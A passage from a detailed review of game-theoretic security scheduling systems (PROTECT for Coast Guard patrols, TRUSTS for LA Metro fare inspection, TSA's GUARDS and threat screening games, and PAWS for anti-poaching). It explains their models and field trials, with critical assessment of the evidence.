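DOBSS's equilibrium schedule leaves several targets equally attractive to the attacker, so a shortfall in coverage at any one of them draws him there, as with the missed patrols in the first section. If coverage at target 4 in the four-target example is 0.1 lower than planned, the loss to a perfect attacker rises from 0.50 to 5.47. The BRQR schedule, though designed for an imperfect attacker, also protects against this kind of mistake by the defender. It has more coverage at target 4 to begin with, so a perfect attacker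 still prefers target 1 and the loss stays at 0.93.

Errors in what the attacker sees, however, helped PROTECT. Shieh and colleagues explain this with an example of two targets, where the defender loses 2 if the first is attacked and 1 if the second is. An attacker who observes accurately chooses the first. If he overestimates its protection, he may switch to the second, which is better for the defender. If he underestimates it, he still attacks the first. Such errors did not help DOBSS's schedule and sometimes hurt it. Random errors in the attacker's payoffs improved both schedules' results, as one would expect from a cautious zero-sum plan.

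All these tests simulated an attacker who followed quantal response, the model PROTECT's schedule is based on. They show that the schedule can tolerate a wrong λ and imperfect patrols, but not how well it would do against attackers who choose differently, such as the volunteers whose choices fitted subjective utility better.

### Boston's patrols before and after

PROTECT's evaluation compared actual patrols before and after the system was introduced, which earlier papers on such systems had not done. Charts in Shieh and colleagues show how often boats visited each area on each day of the week over a number of weeks. Before PROTECT, patrols peaked on day 5 and were scarce on day 2. Boats also favored different high-value areas on different days, although the areas' values had not changed. With PROTECT, the gap on day 2 disappeared and the more valuable areas received more visits throughout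 the week.

For security reasons, the Coast Guard had the counts on the charts obscured, so outsiders cannot tell how large the changes were. It had also redrawn the patrol areas in the meantime, so they cannot be compared one by one. The charts do show that crews carried out the schedules and that an attacker could no longer count on a quiet day 2. Any lottery that ignored the day of the week would have removed the quiet day. The steady ranking of the areas is better evidence for PROTECT in particular, because it requires a lottery weighted by the areas' value, but as with IRIS, such a lottery does not require game theory.

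The Coast Guard also had a team of mock attackers, the Adversarial Perspective Team, judge the patrols from the point of view of people with ties to al-Qaeda. The team considered their intentions, skills and resources, and concluded that the patrols deterred attacks more effectively after PROTECT than before. The published accounts don't include the team's scores or method. An and colleagues report that the team had also given the boat crews new guidance on how to patrol, so it was not a neutral judge, and its conclusion reflects both the schedule and its own advice.

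The same problem affects the other signs of success. Crews had documented no illicit activity in the port before PROTECT and reported some afterwards, and businesses in the port remarked that the Coast Guard seemed to be everywhere. An and colleagues take these reports as evidence that PROTECT works. But the project also led the Coast Guard to redefine what crews do in each area, and crews who look more carefully will report more, whatever route they take.

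The Coast Guard added no boats, so extra boats can't explain the changes. According to Defense Media Network, the patrols exceeded the required number of visits without extra boat hours or crews, and returned more often to the infrastructure with the highest risk. The station also found the schedules easy to use. It received them 60 days at a time, which helped it plan rest, training and maintenance. The schedules need careful protection, because anyone who obtained them would know where each boat was going to be.

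### New York and moving ferries

In February 2012 the researchers moved on to New York, a larger and more complicated port where many targets are ferries. A ferry can be attacked at any point in its crossing, for example by a suicide boat, and its value as a target may change along the way. *Protecting Moving Targets with Multiple Mobile Resources* (Fang, Jiang and Tambe, 2013) models escort boats that protect every ferry within a certain distance. It divides time and the ferry route into steps and gives each possible move of a boat a probability, such as the probability of going from position 3 at noon to position 4 at 12:05. With 10 positions and 20 points in time, one boat has up to 10^20 routes but only 1,900 possible moves.

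If the solver, called CASS, considered attacks only at fixed points in time, the attacker could strike between them, when the escorts might be out of range. CASS therefore finds the moments when a ferry would enter or leave a boat's range during each possible boat movement. Between two such moments, the value of an attack changes linearly, so CASS needs to check only the ends and can cover every possible attack time with a linear program of manageable size. It assumes a zero-sum game, ferries that keep to their timetable, and one attacker who always chooses the best target and time, plans in advance, and does not react to where the boats are that day. *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Spatio-Temporal Security Games* (2017) later gave a fast method for several boats that guard moving targets along a line.

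### How far it spread

Fang and colleagues report that the Coast Guard had used CASS since April 2013. In May 2013, a Business Insider article (Johnson, 2013) credited PROTECT with making millions of passengers feel safe on the Staten Island Ferry. Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020) state in *AI for Social Impact*, a review co-written by Tambe, that the model protected ferries in New York, Boston and Houston. Rear Admiral Daniel Neptun, whose district included Boston and New York, hoped in 2012 that the whole service would eventually use PROTECT, but no public record shows that it did.

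Perrault and colleagues report that the Los Angeles airport police used ARMOR for another ten years after their internal evaluations, and that the air marshals were still using IRIS in 2020, four years after Xu's remark. They do not say whether the Coast Guard was still using PROTECT. A photograph from the US military's media service shows a Coast Guard boat escorting a ferry in New York Harbor in September 2021, but the caption does not mention how the Coast Guard schedules its escorts (DVIDS, 2021). Whether PROTECT still schedules any patrols in 2026 is unknown.

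## Los Angeles Metro: fare inspection and interrupted patrols (TRUSTS)

After airports, flights and harbours, the USC group applied the model to commuters who travel without a ticket. The Los Angeles Metro Rail system required passengers to buy a ticket before boarding but had no gates or turnstiles to stop those who didn't. Officers from the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department checked tickets on trains and at stations and could fine anyone who had none. Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2012), in *TRUSTS*, cite estimates by the consultants Booz Allen Hamilton that 6% of riders had no ticket and that this cost the system $5.6 million a year. They built the department a scheduling program called TRUSTS, short for Tactical Randomization for Urban Security in Transit Systems.

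### A fare against a fine

The Los Angeles Metro had about 300,000 riders a day, any of whom might skip the fare, whereas a terrorist may strike once in decades. Each evader cost the Metro $1.50. Most riders travelled several days a week, so they could learn from experience how often officers checked their usual train. The payoffs were also public, since anyone could look up the fare and the fine, while a terrorist's aims have to be guessed.

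A rider who cares only about money buys a ticket if the expected fine is at least as high as the fare. Evaders could be fined $200, but officers sometimes gave only a warning, so Yin and colleagues assumed a fine of $100. A 1.5% chance of a check is then enough to make this rider buy a ticket.

Each attacker type is a journey, defined by where and when a rider boards and gets off. The Blue Line had 46,630 types, compared with four at the airport. The fare game is easier to solve because it is zero-sum, meaning the Metro receives whatever a rider pays. Each rider picks the cheaper of the fare and the expected fine, and the department wants that amount to be as high as possible. An ordinary linear program can express this without the whole-number variables that DOBSS needed.

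### Patrols as flows

A patrol is a sequence of train rides and station checks, and trillions are possible. Yin and colleagues avoid listing them by drawing a graph with a point for every combination of station and time. Each line between points is a move, either a ride to the next station or a wait at the same one. Every patrol is a path through this graph. The solver computes a number x(e) for each move e, the average number of teams that make it, as if the teams were water flowing through pipes.

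Two more quantities are known in advance. The share of a train's or station's passengers that one team can check during move e is f(e), and p(r) is the share of riders who make journey r. If u(r) is what a rider on journey r pays on average, the program is

maximize the sum of p(r) · u(r) over all journeys r,

subject to these constraints:

- u(r) is at most the fare;
- u(r) is at most the fine times the sum of f(e) · x(e) over the moves e that are part of journey r;
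- at every point between the start and end of a patrol, as many teams leave as arrive;
- the number of teams that start is no more than the department has.

A small line with two stations, A and B, shows how this works. Trains leave both stations at 8:00 and 8:10 and take ten minutes, so the graph has three time steps. It is the morning rush, and each train to B carries 1,000 riders while each train to A carries 200. One team checks 20 tickets in ten minutes, either on a train or among the riders leaving a station. That is 2% of the riders on a crowded train and 10% on a quiet one. The best flow breaks down into three patrols:

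| Patrol | Probability |
|---|---|
| Ride from A to B, then ride back to A | 15% |
| Ride from A to B, then check riders leaving B | 30% |
| Ride from B to A, then ride back to B | 55% |

| Journey | Riders | Chance of a check | Expected fine | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B at 8:00 | 1,000 | 1.5% | $1.50 | $1,500 |
| B to A at 8:00 | 200 | 5.5% | $5.50 | $300 |
| A to B at 8:10 | 1,000 | 1.1% | $1.10 | $1,100 |
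| B to A at 8:10 | 200 | 1.5% | $1.50 | $300 |

The total is $3,200, against $3,600 if everyone bought a ticket. Only the riders on the 8:10 to B do better by evading. If the team made the same patrol every day, it could bring in at most $1,800, because riders on the unchecked trains would travel free. Choosing among the eight possible patrols with equal probability would bring in $2,100.

The air marshals' problem was hard partly because a second team on a flight adds nothing. On a train, a second team can check other cars, so Yin and colleagues add the teams' contributions, and the teams' patrols don't have to depend on one another. The sum can slightly overstate revenue because it can count two fines for the same evader on one trip. In their simulations of four-hour patrols, the actual revenue was at least 96.5% of the program's figure.

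### Patrols that officers can follow

The flow records how many teams pass through each point but not where they came from, which causes two problems. One is that teams may have to change trains too often. Suppose trains from A and C, each carrying a team, meet at B, a station between them. The same flow can be split into patrols that keep both teams on their trains to the end of the line, or into patrols that make both teams change trains at B and go back the way they came. The second split gives officers an extra change to remember and a chance to miss a train.

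The other problem is shift length. A limit on total patrol time restricts only the average, so a program with a one-hour limit could send a team out for two hours on half the days and not at all on the others.

Yin and colleagues solved both problems by adding some of each patrol's history to the graph. They made a copy of the graph for each possible starting time and deleted everything after the end of the shift. They then split each point according to how the team got there, for example on a particular train or by waiting on the platform. This makes changing trains a separate kind of move, so the program can apply a small penalty to it. With no penalty, four-hour patrols averaged between 19 and 27 changes, depending on the line. Accepting 3% less revenue brought the average below ten on all four lines.

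In these simulations, a single team patrolling for four hours a day brought in $1.22 per rider on the Red Line and $1.48 on the Green Line, out of a possible $1.50. The simulations assumed a team could check ten passengers a minute. In the first two real patrols, on the Red Line in January 2012, officers checked 851 passengers in just under eight hours, or about 1.8 a minute. They cited 41 people for fare evasion and arrested three on felony charges. At that pace, a four-hour patrol would reach about 0.3% of the Red Line's 150,000 daily riders, well below the 1.5% needed to make tickets worth buying.

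### When an arrest ruins the schedule

The Sheriff's Department carried out five early trials of the schedules, and interruptions disrupted four of them. An officer who stops to write a citation or deal with an emergency misses the next train and can't follow the rest of the schedule. In the port simulations, the researchers had treated interruptions as random errors in coverage, which helps a planner choose a robust schedule but doesn't tell a delayed crew what to do next.

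Jiang, Yin and colleagues (2013), in *Game-theoretic Randomization for Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, replaced the list with a Markov decision process. This is a standard model of decisions whose results are partly down to chance. It has four parts:

- states, which here are combinations of place and time;
- the actions available in each state, such as boarding a train or checking passengers at the station;
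- the probability that each action leads to each next state;
- rewards, which the planner can use to value things like being free to help a lost child.

A solution, called a policy, gives an instruction for every state, including those a team reaches only after a delay. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy with one fixed instruction per state. Riders could learn such a policy, so the fare game needs random instructions.

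The linear program changes little. The solver still chooses flows, but each action now splits its flow among its possible results. If 50% of patrols try to board a train and one attempt in ten fails, 45% arrive at the next station and 5% stay behind. To turn the flows into instructions, the software divides the flow for each action by the total flow through the state. In the two-station example, 45% of patrols are at B at 8:10, 15% ride back to A and 30% check riders leaving B. The software therefore instructs a team at B at 8:10 to ride back with probability one third and check riders with probability two thirds, however the team got there.

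Now suppose that one time in ten, a call keeps the team on the platform until its train has left, and that the team checks nobody in the meantime.

| How the team handles delays | Revenue |
|---|---|
| No delays occur | $3,200 |
| Original schedule, and the team gives up after a delay | $2,784 |
| Original schedule, and the team follows the instruction for where it is | $2,971 |
| New policy that allows for delays from the start | $3,060 |

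The new policy starts the team at A five times in six and has the following instructions:

| Place and time | Instruction |
|---|---|
| A at 8:00 | Ride to B with probability 60%, otherwise wait |
| B at 8:00 | Ride to A |
| A at 8:10 | Ride to B |
| B at 8:10 | Ride to A with probability 36%, otherwise check riders leaving the station |

Longer patrols lose more to delays because they have more chances to be delayed. If each of 20 checks has a 5% chance of a delay, 36% of patrols finish without one. In *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (2014), Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues simulated six teams on the Red Line for three hours. As the chance of a delay rose from 0 to 25%, revenue fell by 75% if teams gave up after a delay and by 37% if they then chose their actions at random. With the paper's new policies, it fell by 3.6%.

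The effect on evasion was more abrupt. If delayed teams gave up, a 5% chance of delay raised the share of riders who evaded from 11% to 74%. The best schedule leaves many riders close to the point where a ticket is just worth buying, so a small drop in inspections makes them all evade at once. The four-target equilibrium has the same weakness.

Officers received their instructions through a phone app. The software randomly drew the schedules in advance and stored several on the phone, so officers did not have to make random choices on the platform. After a delay, an officer entered the team's location, and the app showed a new schedule starting from the closest matching place and time.

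Nobody knew how often delays would happen or how long they would last, so the researchers generated many versions of the model with random delays of up to 30 minutes and found the best policy for each. They then tested each policy on all the other versions and used the one whose worst result was best.

### The Blue Line trial

The Sheriff's Department let the researchers compare two kinds of schedule on the Blue Line over 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Each day, a team of two officers patrolled for up to two hours. They used game-theoretic schedules on 11 days and schedules that chose every action with equal probability on the other ten. Both kinds came from the app and allowed for delays. The officers did not know which kind they had, and could change a schedule if they thought another location would be more productive. They did so on eight of the ten days with equal-probability schedules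 and never with the game-theoretic ones. The game-theoretic schedules were therefore compared with random schedules that officers often changed using their own judgement, not with schedules written by people.

| Average per 30 minutes | Game-theoretic | Equal probability, with officers' changes |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.8 | 60.9 |
| Evaders caught | 15.5 | 9.6 |
| Warnings | 10.4 | 6.5 |
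| Citations | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Evaders caught per 100 passengers checked | 16.0 | 15.7 |

Delle Fave and colleagues report that the differences in checks, captures, warnings and citations were statistically significant. The last row, calculated from their averages, shows that officers were equally likely to find an evader among the passengers they checked under either schedule. The game-theoretic schedules did better because they sent officers to busier trains and stations, where they could check more people. The researchers acknowledge that they had no time to test a fixed deployment at the busiest places, and argue that riders would eventually learn to avoid it. That objection would not apply to a lottery weighted by passenger numbers, which might have done as well as the game-theoretic schedules.

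The statistical test also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. It treated each half hour as an independent observation, although half hours from the same patrol share the same officers, day and part of the line. There were only 21 patrols, totaling 27 hours. The game-theoretic schedule came first in each pair of days. One of its patrols lasted only ten minutes because the officers made two arrests.

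More importantly, the trial measured captures, while TRUSTS was designed to persuade people to buy tickets, and a schedule that deterred everyone would catch nobody. Delle Fave and colleagues accept that riders could not have learned the odds of inspection in so short a time, and describe the trial as a test of maximin, whose guarantee does not depend on what riders observe. Riders would have had little to fear even if they had learned the odds. Two hours of checks at the faster pace would reach about 0.5% of the Blue Line's 77,000 daily riders. Reaching 1.5% would take about six hours a day, or about nine if officers kept citing only a third of the evaders they caught, even at $200 per citation.

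The trial gives good evidence that the policies for interrupted patrols were practical. After delays, officers asked the app for a new schedule 34 times, and it supplied one each time. The delays averaged 12 minutes and came from writing citations and helping passengers.

### From fares to terrorism and crime

By 2014 the researchers had made fare inspection one part of a larger system called MOPSS (Multi-Operation Patrol Scheduling System), which also scheduled patrols against terrorism and other crime. *Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) describes a counter-terrorism exercise that compared MOPSS with human schedulers. In the morning, about 80 officers protected ten stations using a schedule written by the department's experts, and in the afternoon they used one from MOPSS. The experts needed a full day to write their schedule, which gave every station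 45 minutes regardless of its importance.

Observers at each station rated their agreement with 12 statements about security every half hour. According to Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, the MOPSS schedule scored higher on all but one. However, the officers always used the human schedule first, so they had three hours of practice before using the MOPSS one. The ratings also measure how secure the stations seemed, which may differ from how hard they would be to attack. The clearest benefit was that the software saved a day's work.

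The crime patrols had a smaller trial, in which two teams covered seven stations each for two hours on two days. They wrote five citations and made two arrests, but the trial had no other schedule for comparison.

There appears to be no public record that the Sheriff's Department adopted TRUSTS or MOPSS for everyday use. *Stackelberg Security Games*, the 2018 survey, describes IRIS and PROTECT as in use, but TRUSTS only as having been "evaluated" on the Metro. Two of the survey's five authors, Kiekintveld and Tambe, had worked on TRUSTS and would probably have known of any wider use. Work on the approach continued after the trials. A US patent application, *Game Theory Model for Patrolling an Area That Accounts for Dynamic Uncertainty*, covers the method for interrupted patrols. *Fare inspection patrols scheduling in transit systems using a Stackelberg game approach* (2021) studies the same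 problem, with an operator that draws a new set of patrol routes each day.

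## US passenger screening: matching checks to travellers (GUARDS and threat screening games)

The Transportation Security Administration, which runs US airport security checks, worked with the USC group on two kinds of schedule. GUARDS assigned officers to security work throughout an airport. Threat screening games dealt with the passenger checkpoint, where officers must check every passenger and can choose only how thoroughly to check each one.

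### GUARDS: one program for more than 400 airports

*GUARDS* (Pita, Tambe and colleagues, 2011) describes the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), whose 48,000 officers carry out hundreds of activities, from patrolling the perimeter to screening cargo and airport staff. ARMOR and IRIS each scheduled one kind of protection, so a target either had it or did not. At a TSA airport, several activities can go on in the same area, and an attacker can pick a method that avoids some of them.

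Nobody could list every method of attack for every airport, so GUARDS generates the methods from the list of security activities. For each combination of activities in an area, it adds a method that evades those activities and no others, and each evasion reduces the attacker's payoff. Pita and colleagues call this a security circumvention game.

Suppose an area has three possible checks and one team that can do one of them a day. The attacker gets 9 points for a successful attack and loses 3 for a failed one. He also loses 3 for each check he prepares to evade. If the team does the same check every day, he prepares for that one and gains 6. When the team picks a check at random, he breaks even if he prepares for all three and expects a loss if he prepares for fewer.

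Checks that protect the same area and are equally hard to evade are interchangeable, so the software only has to decide how many from each group to run. With ten areas, three such checks in each and five teams, this reduces the possible allocations from 142,506 to 1,902. DOBSS, the solver used at Los Angeles airport, solved the smaller problem in about a second. Without the grouping, it ran out of memory at five areas.

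TSA headquarters defined the standard activities, and each airport answered questions about its own areas, such as how many people an attack might kill. A formula turned the answers into payoffs, so all airports valued their areas by the same method.

In random test games, Pita and colleagues compared GUARDS with a uniformly random schedule and with a schedule that ignored evasion. Only GUARDS gave the defender a positive average payoff. The simulated attacker behaved as GUARDS assumes, so the result shows how much a defender loses by ignoring evasion if attackers do plan around particular checks.

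In 2011 TSA was testing GUARDS at one undisclosed airport and intended to use it nationwide if the test went well. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) lists GUARDS only as a program TSA had tested. No public record appears to show that TSA used it beyond testing.

### The threat screening game

At a checkpoint the defender cannot leave most targets alone and guard a few, because every passenger needs a check. Brown, Sinha and colleagues (2016), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, built a model for this, the threat screening game. It has four parts:

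- Passengers fall into categories. A category combines a flight with a risk level that TSA assigns.
- Each type of machine can handle a limited number of passengers an hour.
- A screening team is a combination of machines that checks one passenger. Teams differ in how likely they are to detect each method of attack.
- The attacker chooses an hour, a flight and a method. He cannot choose his risk level, so the risk levels act as attacker types, as in the Bayesian game at Los Angeles airport.

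Perrault and colleagues describe how an attacker might choose to arrive when the checkpoint is busy and many of the other passengers are low-risk.

In a small example, 100 passengers for flight A and 100 for flight B arrive in the same hour, all with the same risk level. Two screening teams each use an X-ray machine for bags, and one adds a metal detector while the other adds a body scanner. The scanner can screen only 100 passengers an hour, but the other machines have enough capacity for everyone.

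| Chance of detecting | Gun | Non-metallic explosive |
|---|---|---|
| Metal detector and X-ray | 90% | 0% |
| Body scanner and X-ray | 80% | 80% |

If an attack goes undetected, TSA loses 10 on flight A or 5 on flight B, and the attacker gains the same amount. Both get 0 if the attack is detected. The explosive is always at least as good for the attacker as the gun.

| Passengers sent to the scanner | Loss if he takes flight A | Loss if he takes flight B |
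|---|---|---|
| 50 from each flight | 6 | 3 |
| All 100 from flight A | 2 | 5 |
| 75 from A, 25 from B | 4 | 4 |

The last row is the best plan, because moving a scan from one flight to the other would make the flight that lost it a better target. Officers have to pick the 75 and the 25 passengers at random, so that the attacker cannot tell whether he will be scanned.

### The linear program

The solver looks for n(c, t), the expected number of passengers in category c whom team t checks. The known quantities for a given hour are

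- N(c), the number of passengers in category c;
- E(t, m), the probability that team t detects method m;
- L(r), the number of passengers that machine type r can handle;
- z(k), the probability that the attacker has risk level k;
- Dcov(c) and Dunc(c), TSA's payoffs when an attacker in category c is detected and when he gets through.

An attacker in category c who uses method m is detected with probability

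x(c, m) = the sum over all teams t of E(t, m) · n(c, t) / N(c).

The program is

maximize the sum of z(k) · s(k) over all risk levels k,

subject to these constraints:

- s(k) is at most x(c, m) · Dcov(c) + (1 − x(c, m)) · Dunc(c), for every category c with risk level k and every method m;
- for each machine type r, the passengers sent to teams that use r add up to no more than L(r);
- for each category c, the numbers n(c, t) are zero or more and add up to N(c).

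The constraint makes s(k) TSA's payoff against the most damaging attack open to someone at risk level k. The example has one risk level, with s equal to −4, and the solution sends an expected 75 passengers from flight A and 25 from flight B to the scanner. Brown and colleagues prove that in a zero-sum game each hour can be solved as a separate program without making the solution worse.

Working with expected numbers avoids listing the possible assignments of passengers to teams. There are more than 10^33 of these assignments, according to the survey *Stackelberg Security Games*.

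### When the plan needs half a passenger

The expected number of passengers sent to each check can be a fraction, but any actual assignment must use whole numbers. Choosing at random among whole-number assignments can usually produce the right averages, but sometimes no choice of probabilities does.

In a simple example, there are two passengers and three machines that can each handle one person. One team uses machines 1 and 2, one uses 2 and 3, and one uses 1 and 3. Each team detects every attacker it screens. The only other check is a document check, which detects nobody. The linear program can assign an average of half a passenger to each of the four checks. Each machine then handles one passenger on average, which is within its limit, and the program calculates a 75% chance of detecting an attacker.

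Officers cannot achieve this, because any two of the pairs share a machine. Only one passenger at a time can go through a pair, and the other always gets the document check, so the best they can achieve is 50%. The air marshals' ring of five flights failed for a similar reason.

Brown and colleagues show that the program's answer is safe if, for any two machines, either no team uses both or one of them is used only by teams that also use the other. This rule always holds when there are only two teams, so the example with flights A and B satisfies it. The three-machine example breaks it, because machines 1 and 2 share a team and each also belongs to a team without the other.

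To fix this, the software splits machine 2's limit of one passenger into two whole-number limits, one for the team it forms with machine 1 and one for the team it forms with machine 3, so the single place must go to one team or the other. Doing the same for machine 3 gives four versions of the rules. Each version covers a smaller set of possible plans, all of which officers can carry out. The solver then runs again over mixtures of the four, with a probability for each version. In the example, the resulting plan sends one passenger to a randomly chosen pair of machines and detects 50% of attackers.

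Trying every split would take far too long at a real checkpoint, so the Marginal Guided Algorithm (MGA) uses the unrepaired solution as a guide. If that solution has a whole number of passengers using both machines, MGA keeps that number as the limit. If it doesn't, but a machine has enough spare capacity, MGA rounds the number up. If neither condition holds, it creates two versions, one rounded up and one rounded down. Brown and colleagues prove that the result is optimal if MGA never has to create two versions. In their random games, MGA matched the unrepaired program's payoff even when it had to create them.

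The relative error also shrinks as the numbers grow. If each of the three machines could handle 101 passengers, the program would send 151.5 people through the pairs, and officers could screen 151.

Finding the best plan that officers can carry out is NP-hard in general. Xu traces this difficulty to the problem of getting the most valuable set of passengers through machines with limited capacity, which involves no attacker. If every check needs three machines and each machine has one place left, this means choosing triples that do not overlap, the same problem that made long marshals' tours hard. In the screening tests, column generation, the technique used for the marshals, often hit its limit of 1,000 rounds before finding the best plan and was orders of magnitude slower than MGA.

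### Passengers who do not keep to a timetable

The 2016 game assumes that TSA knows how many passengers from each category will arrive in each hour. Airlines know how many people have booked a flight, but not when they will come to the airport. In the two-flight example, if 140 passengers for flight A turn up instead of 100, the plan sends 105 of them and 25 from flight B to a scanner with room for 100.

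*Staying Ahead of the Game* (Mc Carthy, Vayanos and Tambe, 2017) lets passengers wait into the next hour, with a fixed penalty for each person delayed. Without this option, the plan would have to suit the busiest possible hour and would send almost everyone to the fastest team. The plan also assumes the worst pattern of arrivals, as if the attacker were lucky enough to get it.

There are too many possible arrival patterns to list. If 100 passengers can each arrive in any of three hours, there are 5,151 ways to divide them among the hours, and ten such flights give about 10^37 combinations. Mc Carthy and colleagues make each hour's plan a linear function of how many passengers have arrived so far, so the solver only has to find the coefficients. They then check the queues against a random sample of arrival patterns instead of all of them.

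On small problems this came within about 1.3% of the exact answer. The older game planned for average arrivals and did not account for one capacity limit, which it broke about 98% of the time in simulations, compared with 0.5% for the new method. The new method's payoff was also about 50% better on average, though that figure depends on how the payoffs are scaled.

*Solving Online Threat Screening Games using Constrained Action Space Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that a sample cannot guarantee a limit on the true worst case. Its program learns from simulated arrivals and makes a decision for each passenger rather than for each hour. More flexible plans are harder to run, so *The Price of Usability* (2018) looks for simpler ones. In its checkpoint tests, the simpler plans usually worked almost as well.

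### What became of DARMS

The research was part of a TSA project called the Dynamic Aviation Risk Management Solution, or DARMS. Until a few years earlier, TSA had screened passengers fairly uniformly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Risk-Based Approaches to Airline Passenger Screening*. PreCheck, which began in October 2011, changed this by letting travellers whom TSA considers low-risk keep their shoes on and their laptops packed. TSA (2015) reports that 44% of passengers received expedited screening in 2014. INFORMS, the operations research society, says mathematical models played a direct role in PreCheck's design, though the work it describes is optimisation, not game theory.

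DARMS was meant to calculate a risk for every flight from eight groups of factors, including its passengers, cargo, airports and current intelligence. TSA could then add air marshals or rebook high-risk passengers if the risk exceeded a limit, or relax the checks if it was well below that limit.

The screening game was a proof of concept for the passenger part. Using TSA's six risk levels, it compared checks based only on a traveller's risk level with checks based on both risk level and flight. The two approaches did equally well when the flights were identical, and the second gained a growing advantage as the flights became less alike. As in the tests of DOBSS and IRIS, the more flexible approach could not do worse in the model, so only the size of its advantage is informative.

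DARMS also needed estimates of how much each security measure reduces risk, alone and in combination. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that TSA could compare some measures at the checkpoint and in baggage screening, but had no tool for the whole system and was not building one. According to the 2018 survey, TSA was still evaluating the screening game, and in 2020 Perrault and colleagues mentioned tests with real airport data. No later public source appears to report that TSA adopted DARMS or formally ended it.

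Risk-based screening has continued in a coarser form. TSA checks travellers' names against watch lists before departure, then gives them expedited, standard or enhanced screening. The Washington Times (2025) reports that in June 2025 Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem closed Quiet Skies, a $200 million-a-year programme that flagged travellers for extra scrutiny and assigned air marshals to watch them. Noem said it had not stopped any terrorist activity, and there were concerns about political misuse.

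### Who gets the closer check

Sorting travellers by risk can discriminate by ethnicity or religion even when the official rules mention neither, because travel patterns and countries visited can stand in for them. It can also burden people TSA knows little about. TSA's 2015 presentation describes the policy as concentrating on "unknowns" and speeding up known travellers, and one way to become known is to fly often. Nearly everyone in a high-risk category is innocent. If ten of 800 million passengers a year were attackers, a group whose members were 100 times as likely as average to be attackers would still contain only one attacker per 800,000 people.

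Some of the evidence behind the sorting is also weak. GAO found no valid evidence for most of the behaviours that TSA officers had learned to treat as suspicious. According to HSToday's report on another GAO review, TSA's analysis of its rules for picking travellers covered only Quiet Skies and left out 93% of them.

TSA replies that it cannot give everyone the closest check. In its presentation, it calls a one-size-fits-all approach "unsustainable" when passenger numbers are rising and budgets are not. It has since lost staff. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *TSA Modernization Testimony* (2026), more than 1,100 screening officers left during the shutdown of October and November 2025, and an estimated 1,500 more have quit since. During a 76-day shutdown of the department in 2026, some queues lasted more than three hours.

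TSA's best checks are scarce, so it has to ration them, and it can do this in different ways. In the two-flight example, a traveller's chance of a scan depends only on the flight. Rationing by risk level works differently in the model. Suppose an undetected attack on one flight causes a loss of 10. The flight has 100 passengers TSA calls high-risk and 100 it calls low-risk, and the scanner can again check 100 of them. TSA believes there is a 60% chance that an attacker would be in the high-risk group.

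| Share scanned, high-risk and low-risk | Loss if the 60% estimate is right | Loss if the attacker can join either group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 5.2 | 10 |
| 75% and 25% | 5.6 | 8 |
| 50% and 50% | 6.0 | 6 |

The linear program chooses the first row. It would do the same if the estimate were 51%, even though scanning only the high-risk group would then lower the loss only from 6 to 5.92. A tiny difference in estimated risk would decide who always gets the scan and who never does. The estimate is also based on little data, because there are so few attackers to learn from. In its presentation, TSA calls government watch lists the best available stand-in for unknown terrorists, but a group that officials have suspected more in the past will look riskier on those lists.

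The last column matters for security as well as fairness. A terrorist group that can recruit someone from the low-risk category, or get a member into it, avoids the scanner. TSA listed this danger, as "legal or illegal joining risk", among the things to assess before calling a population low-risk.

One more linear constraint in the program can limit how differently the two groups are treated. The middle row is the best plan if the shares may differ by no more than 50 percentage points. It does 0.4 worse than the plan without the limit if TSA's estimate is right, and 2 better if the attacker can choose his group. TSA could calculate this tradeoff for its own flights, although the answer would still depend on its estimates of who is dangerous.

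## Wildlife parks: ranger patrols against poachers (PAWS)

The TSA has almost no attackers to learn from, whereas park rangers find evidence of poaching all year round. In Uganda's Murchison Falls National Park, they recorded signs of it in about one in seven of the square kilometres they patrolled in a typical three-month period. Researchers can therefore fit their model of the attacker to real poachers' choices. *Dual-Mandate Patrols* (2020) uses the term "green security games" for Stackelberg games about poaching, illegal logging and overfishing, in which the two sides meet repeatedly.

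The evidence of poaching has large gaps. Many poachers hide wire snares in the grass and come back for the animal later, so rangers usually find a snare without its owner, and they miss many snares entirely. They also have too much ground to cover. A 2007 study in Tanzania found one ranger per 167 square kilometres, while New York has about 28 police officers per square kilometre. Rangers travel on foot or by motorbike, and lakes and steep slopes limit where they can go.

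### Learning from snares and confessions

*Adaptive Resource Allocation for Wildlife Protection against Illegal Poachers* (Yang, Ford and colleagues, 2014) introduced PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, which the USC group designed for Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. PAWS divides the park into one-kilometre squares and treats each as a target. A poacher gains more where there are more animals and less where he has to travel far. If rangers catch him, he pays a fine and has made the journey for nothing.

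PAWS predicts a poacher's choice with subjective utility quantal response, the model that weighs coverage, gain and penalty. The model predicted the choices of about 760 online players better when researchers fitted separate weights to each player than when they used one set for everyone. PAWS therefore assumes that the weights vary from poacher to poacher, so the rangers are in effect playing a Bayesian game with infinitely many attacker types.

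Rangers have two kinds of evidence about these weights. A captured poacher may confess where he set his snares, and PAWS can then estimate his weights from his choices under several patrol schedules. Confessions are rare, and rangers more often find snares they can't link to a particular poacher, which are little help in estimating any one person's weights. PAWS uses the confessions to estimate how weights vary among poachers, then adjusts that estimate until the predicted distribution of snares matches the one rangers found. It calculates a new patrol schedule and repeats the process after the next round of patrols, which might last a month.

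In simulations with 20 targets, 50 crimes and three captures per round, using both kinds of evidence gave better schedules than using either alone. However, the simulated poachers behaved as the model assumes and knew the patrol probabilities exactly. The method also assumes that captured poachers confess everything and that the snares rangers find are spread across the park in the same way as those they miss.

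### Routes on paper and on foot

The first trials exposed a simpler problem with the first version of PAWS, which treated the whole park as flat grassland. *Deploying PAWS* (Fang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016) describes a three-day test in Queen Elizabeth National Park in spring 2014 and a four-day patrol in a Malaysian forest that November. In Uganda, one planned route crossed a body of water, and the rangers walked along the water instead. In Malaysia, the software sent the team north over ground so steep that they turned northwest.

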